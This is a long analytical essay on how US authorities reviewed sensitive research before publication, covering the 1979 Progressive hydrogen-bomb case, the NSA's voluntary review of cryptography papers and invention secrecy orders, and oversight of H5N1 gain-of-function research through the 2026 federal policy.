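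Warren, who had no training in physics, decided from the court papers which physicists to believe. He did not have the experts cross-examined, and he declined a suggestion that he appoint his own panel because he thought it would only add more opinions. A panel would at least have given him a technical reading from people whom neither side had chosen.

### Warren's reasoning on irreparable harm

Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since doing so takes large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He argued that ideas that look elementary afterwards can be hard to find, citing an oversight by French physicists in the late 1930s that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first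 American test. He thought a delay could matter a great deal even if other countries would eventually succeed.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war, which no court could reverse. He called this the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government might stop the publication of troop movements in wartime, and Warren treated the article as the modern equivalent. He wrote that the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them.

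This argument's main weakness is that it compares how bad the two mistakes would be but not how likely they are. Nuclear war is so terrible that almost any chance of contributing to it would outweigh a magazine article, so the same reasoning would justify suppressing a great deal of physics. The government itself claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that other countries would get the weapons, or get them earlier. Warren wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster. In the last of his findings of fact, he wrote that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", without explaining in between how the possibility had become a certainty. An enemy who learns when a troopship sails can sink it that week, but a government that read Morland's article would still have needed factories, materials, scientists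 and a decision to build the bomb.

Warren's defenders can reply that immediacy is the wrong test for knowledge that does its damage slowly, because the knowledge will have spread by the time the danger is immediate. That is a serious argument for a different legal test, but Warren held that the government had met the existing one.

Warren was also too quick to dismiss the public's interest in the details. The editors wanted to prove that official secrecy was ineffective, and the best proof was an accurate account by an outsider. Without the technical passages, readers would have had to take Morland's word for it. Some evidence does support Warren on how hard the work was, though. Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded.

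Before issuing the injunction on 26 March, Warren offered the parties mediation, an idea he took from the Federation of American Scientists. A panel of two weapons scientists and two media representatives, all with clearances, would have worked under a lawyer or retired judge and reported on the specific deletions within ten days. The editors declined, and their lawyer explained that they did not regard their First Amendment rights as negotiable (The Press, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, 1979).

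### How the case spread the information

Before the lawsuit, a reader of Morland's article would have had only a freelance journalist's word that the design was right. To justify the injunction, Warren had to find that the article was dangerous, which meant finding that it was largely correct. He wrote in a public ruling that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything yet published, and that there was no correct public description of the type of design used in American weapons. A foreign scientist who obtained a copy would then have known that it was worth studying.

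In June Warren explained why official confirmation matters. The magazine had asked him to lift the injunction, partly because newspapers and magazines had since printed some of the same ideas. Warren refused, citing an earlier court's distinction between a reporter's guess and a statement by someone "in a position to know of it officially". He regarded the new articles as speculation that had not revealed the secret. By the same reasoning, his own finding in March had made Morland's speculation much more valuable.

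On 25 April, scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn, warning that the government had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. The documents that worried them included the Secretary of Defense's affidavit. The Energy Department classified their letter. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* says that seven newspapers then published it. One of them, the Berkeley student paper the *Daily Californian*, printed excerpts on 11 June and the whole letter two days later, despite a court order.

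The government had also released part of the secret itself. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. It was one of two that officials had declassified by mistake, and the public had been able to read both for several years. In June the government agreed in writing that one of these reports contained the essential concepts. It removed both from the shelves and argued that everything else the magazine had cited was "literature of speculation". This would have helped anyone trying to reconstruct the design, because it showed which two of the magazine's sources were reliable.

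Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. He ruled that their mistaken declassification had not put them in the public domain, and that the government could still restrain others from publishing their contents. The ruling is legally defensible, because a clerk's error should not force the government to publish the same secret again, but it leaves open the practical question of how much the injunction was still protecting.

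His opinion also compared how fully the published literature covered each of the essential concepts. MTSU recounts that the opinion was classified, so the defendants could not read the judge's reasons for keeping the injunction in place. The secrecy served a purpose, because the comparison showed which concept was best hidden. The opinion has since appeared in the law reports.

### The government withdraws

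Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, had run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. Hansen had understood that a decision to classify a design could indicate that it was accurate.

On 27 August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing how much he had learned from public sources, and gave copies of the letter to several newspapers. His design was not as good as Morland's, which he had not seen. The department classified the letter and got a court order against the *Daily Californian*, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, in the magazine's home city, printed it. The government then asked the courts to drop its cases against both *The Progressive* and the student paper, saying there was nothing left to protect.

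The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes a different explanation from Allan Adler of the American Civil Liberties Union, who said the department withdrew after its officials told a Senate subcommittee that the information was on open library shelves. The library discovery surely weakened the government's position, but the government kept defending the injunction for months afterward. The timing suggests that the Hansen letter was the immediate cause.

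Even the government's withdrawal from the case revealed information. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a newspaper report on the government's motion to dismiss, quotes unnamed sources who suspected that scientists had helped a reporter at the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, because his articles repeated some of Morland's mistakes. His editor replied that both men might have used the same public materials. Either way, readers learned that Morland's article contained mistakes and that they could look for them by comparing it with the *Sentinel* articles. The government also said that some of its own secret court filings were more sensitive than Morland's article.

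The injunction delayed the article by about half a year, until *The Progressive* published it in its November issue. A month later Morland improved it with corrections drawn from one of the Los Alamos reports, Hansen's letter and other material he had gathered during the case.

The harm that Warren feared is hard to detect. It is disputed whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and a country that did would not have needed Morland's article. This is weak evidence that publication was harmless, because a weapons programme that had used the article would probably have kept that secret.

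### What the courts left undecided

No appeal court ever ruled on the injunction, and the magazine's lawyers were partly to blame. On 2 July, the Supreme Court majority refused to order a faster appeal because the lawyers had taken 81 days over their opening brief and had accepted a hearing date of 10 September (FindLaw, 1979). A separate opinion objected that appeal courts should test the grounds for such an injunction without unnecessary delay. Morland and his editors learned only from the court that their lawyers had given up the right to a quick hearing. The appeal court dismissed the case on 1 October, after the government withdrew. Its published entry, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), gives no reasons.

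It therefore remains unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private person's own work as born secret. No appeal court considered the government's later argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all, or whether a court may silence people based on evidence they cannot read. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings and left the "born secret" rule in place. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the publications. Other courts may consult Warren's opinion as precedent but need not follow it, and a publisher in Morland's position today could not be sure of winning.

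### When a review can avoid disclosing what it protects

An objection to publication reveals information when outsiders can see it and know that the reviewer has access to the truth. Courts have particular difficulty objecting without revealing anything. Under the test Warren applied, a judge can stop publication only on finding that it would cause grave harm, and an incorrect bomb design would cause none. Even an injunction with no published reasons would therefore suggest that the article was right. Criminal trials pose a similar problem. The Senate Intelligence Committee heard that officials sometimes abandon leak investigations because pursuing them would force the government to disclose more secrets.

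Officials can avoid confirming anything by staying silent. The Energy Department now forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm the classification or technical accuracy of classified information that has become public. A briefing by EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, explains that a comment can make such information more credible. The rule works only if officials also apply it to false claims, since a reporter who hears "that's wrong" about nine claims and "no comment" about the tenth can guess that the tenth is true. The rule would have forbidden the check that the magazine's editors asked for. Silence also means letting a dangerous article appear. It would probably have been the better choice for Morland's article, which would have come out in a small magazine as an unconfirmed theory with mistakes. But officials in March 1979 could not have known that suppression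 would fail.

A private objection can work if the author cooperates. In 1950 *Scientific American* changed an article by Bethe at the Atomic Energy Commission's request and burned 3,000 printed copies. But the author must then keep quiet about the changes, and Morland's editors wanted a public argument about secrecy. A reviewer can also make each objection less informative by examining every paper in a field and asking for cuts that extend beyond the dangerous passage. Harmless papers would then face delays and needless deletions.

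The department's rules have required both silence and disclosure. The order to stay silent in the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013) came directly after a section on information that private people produce. Under that section, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy could classify such information, personally and in writing, and the department then had to publish a notice that it had done so. This protected authors from arbitrary decisions by junior officials and let the public see that the power was in use. But even a vague notice would have revealed that someone outside the government had produced something worth hiding.

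## The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers

The editors of *The Progressive* refused to negotiate over deletions. American cryptographers faced a similar demand from the NSA in the same years, and in 1981 a committee drawn largely from their professional societies proposed a compromise in which authors would show the NSA their papers before publication but could ignore its advice. The NSA's earlier attempts at control had brought it bad publicity and little secrecy.

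### Why academic research alarmed the NSA

The NSA feared that published research would damage both its codebreaking and its protection of American codes. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) explains why. A foreign government that read about a weakness in its own system could switch to one that the NSA couldn't break. An American academic might also unknowingly publish a principle that the government's machines relied on. Those machines stay in service for decades. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that some equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030.

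Few people outside government had studied codes before the 1970s. But banks and other businesses were starting to send valuable data between computers, and university researchers had begun working on ways to protect it. One result was public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Wallerstein points out that strong commercial encryption would defend the country against fraud and foreign sabotage, so too much secrecy could weaken national security.

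### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was planning a symposium with several papers on encryption, to warn that it and the speakers might face prosecution under arms-export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

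Justice Department lawyers advised the White House in May 1978 that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought that a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, and the Defense Department's general counsel disagreed with the opinion. For almost two years, until a House subcommittee published the opinion in 1980, researchers did not know that the government's own lawyers doubted that the rules could lawfully restrain them.

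George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university had applied for a patent on it. On 21 April 1978 he received a Patent Office order, issued at the NSA's request, to keep the device's principles secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. Davida also had to name everyone he had sent his technical report to, although the department's secretary might have given it to anyone who asked.

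The *Milwaukee Sentinel* reported the order, the *New York Times* followed, and on 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice cancelling it. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He added that the NSA would not have sought an order if Davida had published in a journal. The law covers only inventions for which someone seeks a patent, so it could not have stopped him from doing so.

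Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order at about the same time for a cheap device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October. Inman said that a new senior committee had disagreed about the device and that he had chosen to err on the side of security. But Nicolai's order was already in force when Inman created the committee after the publicity over Davida, so Inman may have been describing a later decision to keep the order. He also complained that the inventors' publicist was using the order as an advertisement. The government's objection suggested to outsiders that the work was good, as the injunction against Morland's article had.

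In October 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director and called for a dialogue with academics. He indicated that the NSA would like powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act. The House committee found no law that made private ideas in cryptography "born classified", but warned that regulation or agreement might give them that status if Congress did nothing.

A dispute over research money made the academics more suspicious. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA wanted to pay for the work itself. According to Wallerstein, Inman had also written to the foundation that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Adleman said he would not take NSA money because he feared losing it if he refused to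 let the agency classify his work. The foundation funded him that December, on condition that he give it up to 60 days to review any potentially classifiable results before he published them. Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free from restraint "until now".

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, held a meeting in May 1979 in response to the Davida order and Inman's call for a dialogue. The meeting led to the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the National Science Foundation funded. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel Daniel Schwartz, university administrators, and nominees of the mathematical, computing and engineering societies. Werner Baum, the chairman, had been chancellor of Davida's campus when the secrecy order arrived.

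Schwartz suggested that the group accept provisionally, and on faith, that publishing cryptography could sometimes endanger the country, since security rules prevented the NSA from showing why. In May 1980 the members voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether to recommend it. None of them sought a clearance to examine the evidence. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed the meeting, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had been NSA consultants. By mid-September the group's public members had not received the Justice Department's opinion, although the NSA had known its contents for two years.

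The group rejected compulsory review partly because its members lacked the evidence to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under a September 1980 draft of its report, an advisory committee would still have recommended whether the government should try to stop a disputed paper. The final version, published in a computing journal as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981), made the whole process voluntary.

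Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the report as proof that controls were needed. His fear was reasonable, given the powers Inman had said he wanted. The dissent was also public. The journal *Cryptologia* published it in 1981, as Gutmann (2026) recalls in *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*.

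### How the review worked

The procedure had five steps:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies, decided which research areas to cover, and invited authors to submit papers.
2. An author who agreed sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned the paper promptly. If it wanted changes, deletions or a delay, it explained why "to the extent feasible".
4. The author could accept the request, refuse it, or ask a five-member committee to review it. The NSA's director appointed two of the members and the president's science adviser appointed three.
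5. The author and the journal decided what to publish, whatever the NSA or the committee had advised.

Anyone could read these rules and see that participation was voluntary, but the NSA sent its individual requests to authors privately. Some of its reasons could be classified, so authors might have to decide whether to cut a passage without knowing how much harm it could do. The public learned nothing from a private request, unlike from Warren's injunction, but the author learned which passage the NSA considered important.

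By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the procedure and judged that two had implications for national security. The parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein does not identify the papers or say whether the authors changed them, so the number of changes requested may differ from the number of papers that raised concerns. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, which suggests that a substantial share of authors took part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology already routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

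### What the review protected

The scheme could not have kept a major discovery secret for long. Authors could decline to take part, and those who took part had already sent their papers to a journal. Foreign researchers had even less reason to consult the NSA. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through. Inman told Congress that the government had already examined every idea academics had published, usually some years earlier. If so, other governments' codebreakers may also have found some of those ideas, and withholding an American paper about them would have kept nothing from those governments.

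Inman also testified that publication in the United States had already caused the loss of vital information. He said the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases but that he could not describe them in public. His claim may well have been true, but neither the study group nor the researchers whose papers he wanted to review could check it.

A Commerce Department study that reached Congress in 1980 concluded that publishing technical data usually did little harm to national security, because readers rarely master a technology without help from the people who developed it. That conclusion is less reassuring for cryptography. Davida told the House subcommittee that the new microprocessors let people turn an almost abstract idea into a machine overnight. He meant that the government could not restrict applications without restricting theory, but his point also implies that a published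 theory could quickly help a foreign government.

The most plausible benefit for the NSA was early warning. Reading a paper before publication gave the agency some time to consider whether American equipment was at risk. Early warning works even if the author refuses every change, and it places little burden on the author.

Cryptography was also unusually easy to review. Wallerstein noted that the field had only a few dozen researchers, few papers caused problems, and the NSA was technically competent and a direct user of the research. He thought that in other fields, the government would find it far harder to judge a single paper's effect on national security.

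Voluntary review did not end the conflict. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of material for open meetings and prepublication clauses in government research grants and contracts among the causes of friction with academics. The government had also used export rules to restrict the presentation of academic research at open meetings in the United States. A researcher who could refuse the NSA's advice might therefore still have to satisfy a funding agency or an export official.

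### Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act

The orders against Davida and Nicolai came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which remains in force. The Patent Office screens applications against lists of sensitive technologies and shows the relevant ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order secrecy and withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings and 43 covered applications that did not.

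The inventor may learn almost nothing about the decision. David Pelton Moore, who had developed a rubber-based explosive, spent a year under a secrecy order in the 1950s and never found out which agency had requested it. The standard form did not name the agency until April 1980. The order also ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production of the explosive. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

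The number of secrecy orders, at least, is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 in force at the end of September 2024, the latest year it covers, compared with 6,149 at the end of 1958. Agencies obtained 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the NSA only two.

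Outsiders can see the sharp rise but cannot tell whether inventors were producing more dangerous technology or officials had broadened their criteria. In its account of the 2018 figures, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the government had not released the criteria. The totals also omit inventions that the government considers too sensitive for a patent application. In 1937 an Army board decided not to file patent applications for two inventions by the cryptologist William Friedman, and Congress later paid him $100,000 for his lost rights.

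Most secrecy orders continue from year to year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). An agency that reviews its old orders closely may find that it needs few of them. In the late 1970s the NSA reviewed its own and dropped 62 in one year. By 1980 it had seven left. Six covered inventions from the 1930s, which Inman described as brilliant work that still deserved protection.

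## Reviews of bird-flu research in the United States

In 2011 the US government had to judge two papers on bird flu. The NSA had understood the cryptography papers it read because it used such research itself, but many of the people best able to assess the bird-flu papers did similar research or worked for the agency that had paid for it. A federal advisory board recommended publishing the papers without key details, then reversed this recommendation three months later at a closed meeting. Most disputes since then have been about proposed experiments and whether the public may know who approved them.

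### Two papers and a plan to redact them

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people and can kill them, but it does not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study human respiratory disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, supported both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

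Before either journal published, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which cannot give journals orders. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) describes the board as an independent expert committee that advises NIH, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other federal bodies.

In December 2011 the board recommended withholding key details of both studies. Its members feared that someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, an article from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The journals would print redacted papers and selected scientists would get the full text, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory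 board reverse its stance*. This might have preserved much of the research's value for defence, since people who monitor wild viruses could have learned which changes to look for. But someone would have had to choose recipients in many countries, and all of them would have had to keep the details secret.

The advice was public, unlike the NSA's private requests to authors. Months before either paper appeared, anyone interested therefore learned that both laboratories had succeeded and that experts thought the methods worth hiding.

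In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies in Geneva. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to some scientists. Fouchier told an open meeting that month that his virus spread less easily and caused less severe disease than the first press reports had suggested, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

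### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. On the first day, the government issued a new policy for overseeing dual-use research in the life sciences, according to the chronology in the National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013).

In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the NSABB unanimously recommended communicating Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The members still had dual-use concerns, but they said that additional information had changed their "risk/benefit calculation". They did not think the data would immediately enable anyone to misuse the research. This did not rule out the slower kind of harm that had worried Judge Warren in the hydrogen-bomb case. MDedge noted that the board's statement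 did not describe the revisions. Outsiders could read the votes and a general reason for them, but could not tell what had persuaded the majority.

In April Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused officials of steering the meeting. He had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, and he directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP's news. In a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, he wrote that NIH staff had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. He thought the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits. He also called a security briefing "incomplete" and "useless", according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*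 (2012). The public learned of the complaint because someone leaked the letter to the news departments of *Science* and *Nature*.

Patterson replied that there had been no "right answer" that NIH wanted to steer the board towards. She said the additional flu experts had come to inform the discussion and present epidemiological findings from the WHO meeting. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* adds that she had sent the draft agenda to the members on 21 March and found no comments on it from Osterholm in her email.

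That is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate bias, since a member who objected to the speakers could have said so beforehand. But there was still a conflict of interest, because NIH had paid for the research and its staff organised the meeting that decided whether it was too dangerous to publish. The board had good reason to hold the security briefing and the discussion of unpublished methods in private. Publishing a list of the speakers, with a summary of what each had argued, would have let outsiders assess Osterholm's complaint without revealing anything about the virus. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

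### P3CO and its undisclosed reviewers

A journal receives a paper only after the experiment is over and several people know how to repeat it, so the government shifted its attention to funding decisions. In autumn 2014 it paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review system called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO).

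The P3CO policy covered proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are germs that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, describes the review process. After ordinary scientific review, a committee at the NIH institute considering the proposal for funding decided whether the policy applied. If it did, the researcher could agree to a department-level review, change or remove the relevant work, or submit a new proposal. In the department-level review, a group at HHS examined the risks, the benefits and the plans for reducing the risks, then made a recommendation to the funding agency.

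HHS published the framework for these decisions but did not name the members of the review group, open its deliberations to the public or, at first, announce the approvals. In February 2019 *Science* reported that HHS had approved H5N1 projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories in 2018.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected in the *Washington Post* later that month. They doubted that anyone should do the experiments. They also argued that as long as the deliberations stayed secret, nobody outside government could judge how officials had reached their decision or how rigorous they had been. HHS defended the confidentiality by saying that grant applications contain proprietary information and that reviewers speak more frankly in private.

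Both of the department's reasons have some force. A rival laboratory could profit from an unpublished research plan, and a reviewer may hesitate to criticise a prominent colleague in public. These reasons justify withholding the application and the record of who said what, but they do little to justify hiding the group's membership or the fact that it had approved something. The public had the most at stake, because an escaped virus could infect anyone, yet it had no part in the review and did not know that one was under way. By contrast, Oppenheimer could at least ask to see the files on him, and Morland's lawyers could read the secret affidavits.

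GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the policy did not make clear how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. The auditors could not confirm that the group had all the technical expertise it needed because so little was known about its members. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the secrecy was also inconsistent with other HHS reviews.

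The NSABB knew who the reviewers were. A few members of Congress also knew, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article from U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure. The NSABB (2023) found that the reviewers appeared to have appropriate expertise and that the process protected sensitive information and allowed open discussion, but it said that public trust required more transparency. Publishing the names that HHS was withholding would probably have strengthened its case, since people who had seen them were apparently satisfied.

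### How many projects the group reviewed

HHS later put a summary of the reviews online. As of July 2025, it showed that NIH had referred four projects to the group since 2018. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable for funding, and NIH did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the group recommended changes that would raise the benefits and lower the risks, but concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question.

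This record suggests that the group did more than approve whatever it received. The record's main limitation is that it covers only the projects that NIH referred. It would omit a project if the researcher dropped the risky part before referral, or if NIH officials wrongly judged the project to be outside the policy. The NSABB also thought that NIH referred few projects for closer scrutiny, according to U.S. Right to Know.

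For comparison, NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins listed in the separate policies on dual-use research. Work with a listed pathogen does not necessarily make it more dangerous, so the figure does not prove that NIH referred too few projects to the group. But it does show how many projects raised that possibility, and officials could have published it years earlier without describing any experiments.

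GAO found that HHS agencies already shared this kind of information within the government. In December 2024 they gave the president's homeland security adviser the outcomes of their dual-use reviews and the measures for reducing risk. Food and Drug Administration officials said they did not publish such information because no rule required it. Officials at two other HHS agencies said they would support publishing totals, including how many projects the agencies had turned down because of risk. When GAO recommended in January 2026 that HHS share more of this information with the public, HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It had responded the same way to GAO's 2023 recommendations, which it had still not carried out by December 2025.

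### Attempts at repair

The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* compared GAO's 2023 report with a draft report by the NSABB and found that both bodies wanted clearer rules on which projects need review, more openness about the review itself, and oversight of privately funded research. The NSABB also noted that no comparable system covered enhanced pathogens of animals or plants.

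In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy to replace P3CO and the older rules on dual-use research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for another replacement. In the meantime it suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", its term for experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society.

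The order asked for audits, stronger enforcement and more public transparency. Institutions that receive federal money would have to report such research, including privately funded work where the law allowed. The public would be able to see information about the projects, including some that the government had stopped, with exceptions for national security and legitimate intellectual property.

NIH made a different kind of review more public a few weeks later. Institutions that receive its money for work with engineered genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee, a local body that checks whether experiments are safe and the laboratory is suitable. Since 1 June 2025, NIH has expected these institutions to post the minutes of each committee meeting on a public website as soon as the committee approves them. According to GAO, NIH regards the minutes as a record of the reasons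 for each decision, including the risk assessment. NIH also began publishing the membership of every active committee registered with it.

In August 2026 NIH proposed going further by requiring institutions to post all incident reports online, including reports of minor accidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH (NIH 2026, table of changes). Incident reports are currently available through freedom-of-information requests. Institutions would also have to keep a current list of committee members on their websites and use standard templates for minutes and incident reports. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public until 19 October to respond.

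The same draft would let one member, or a small group, approve certain lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf. This would save time, but a decision by one person involves no discussion to record, so the minutes might improve while covering fewer decisions.

### Federal policy in late 2026

On 20 July 2026, the U.S. government published the replacement that the executive order required, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project that might become such research can still receive funding, but a new independent third-party body must first review it and advise the funding agency, which makes the decision.

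The policy addresses several complaints about P3CO:

| Layer of the review | P3CO | The policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HHS did not publish their names | The body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest |
| Findings | HHS put a short summary of four projects online | The body must report publicly each year on its recommendations |
| Projects that researchers say are exempt | NIH decided which projects to refer | The body may audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is exempt |

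The audits may matter most, because they let the body look for projects that should have reached it but did not. But the policy does not require the body to publish its audit findings, and it does not specify who will receive the members' names. ASPR, an HHS agency, introduces the policy on a page titled *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The page describes a "public-facing" body, which suggests that the names will be public.

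The annual report must not compromise national security, the safety and security of research, confidential business information, sensitive personal information or intellectual property. Each exception is defensible, but together they cover nearly every reason a reviewer might give for withholding information, and the body that writes the report will also decide when they apply. That body's independence is uncertain, because the agencies that fund the research will set it up and its members will include government officials.

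The policy has no clear equivalent of the executive order's public source of information. Institutions must report privately funded research of this kind to their main federal funder every year, but the agencies will treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Agencies will send their own annual reports to three White House offices. The policy provides for only the review body's report to be made public.

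The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to create the review body. It set two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days (17 November) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. NIH adopted the shorter one in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH also said that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Those projects can proceed to review once the guidance and the review body are both in place.

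Many scientists thought the rules themselves were unclear. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some who favoured tighter regulation feared that vague wording would complicate decisions about which studies the government will support. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories could stop research needed for future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective and transparent criteria. Without such criteria, a reader of the annual report could learn that the body had rejected a project but not whether it would reject a similar one the next year.

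The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025, would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board. Federal funding for high-risk research would require the board's approval, whereas the body in the July policy only makes recommendations.

### Does openness improve these reviews?

The evidence that openness improves oversight is mostly indirect. GAO based its case on general standards for good oversight and did not compare the accidents or decisions of open and closed committees. Two cases offer some support. In 2019 reporters revealed approvals that HHS had given the year before, which led to a public argument about undisclosed reviewers. Publishing the number of referrals let outsiders ask whether the rules covered too little. In both cases openness exposed a possible weakness in the process but did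 not show that the reviewers had approved an unsafe experiment.

The safety record is also inconclusive. None of the literature that GAO examined identified an outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from this type of research. One article from 2023 described the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible result. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed also thought this possible, and another considered it proven beyond reasonable doubt. This disagreement is a reason to publish how reviewers assess the risk of accidents, because after an outbreak people may not trust an assessment that officials had not published beforehand.

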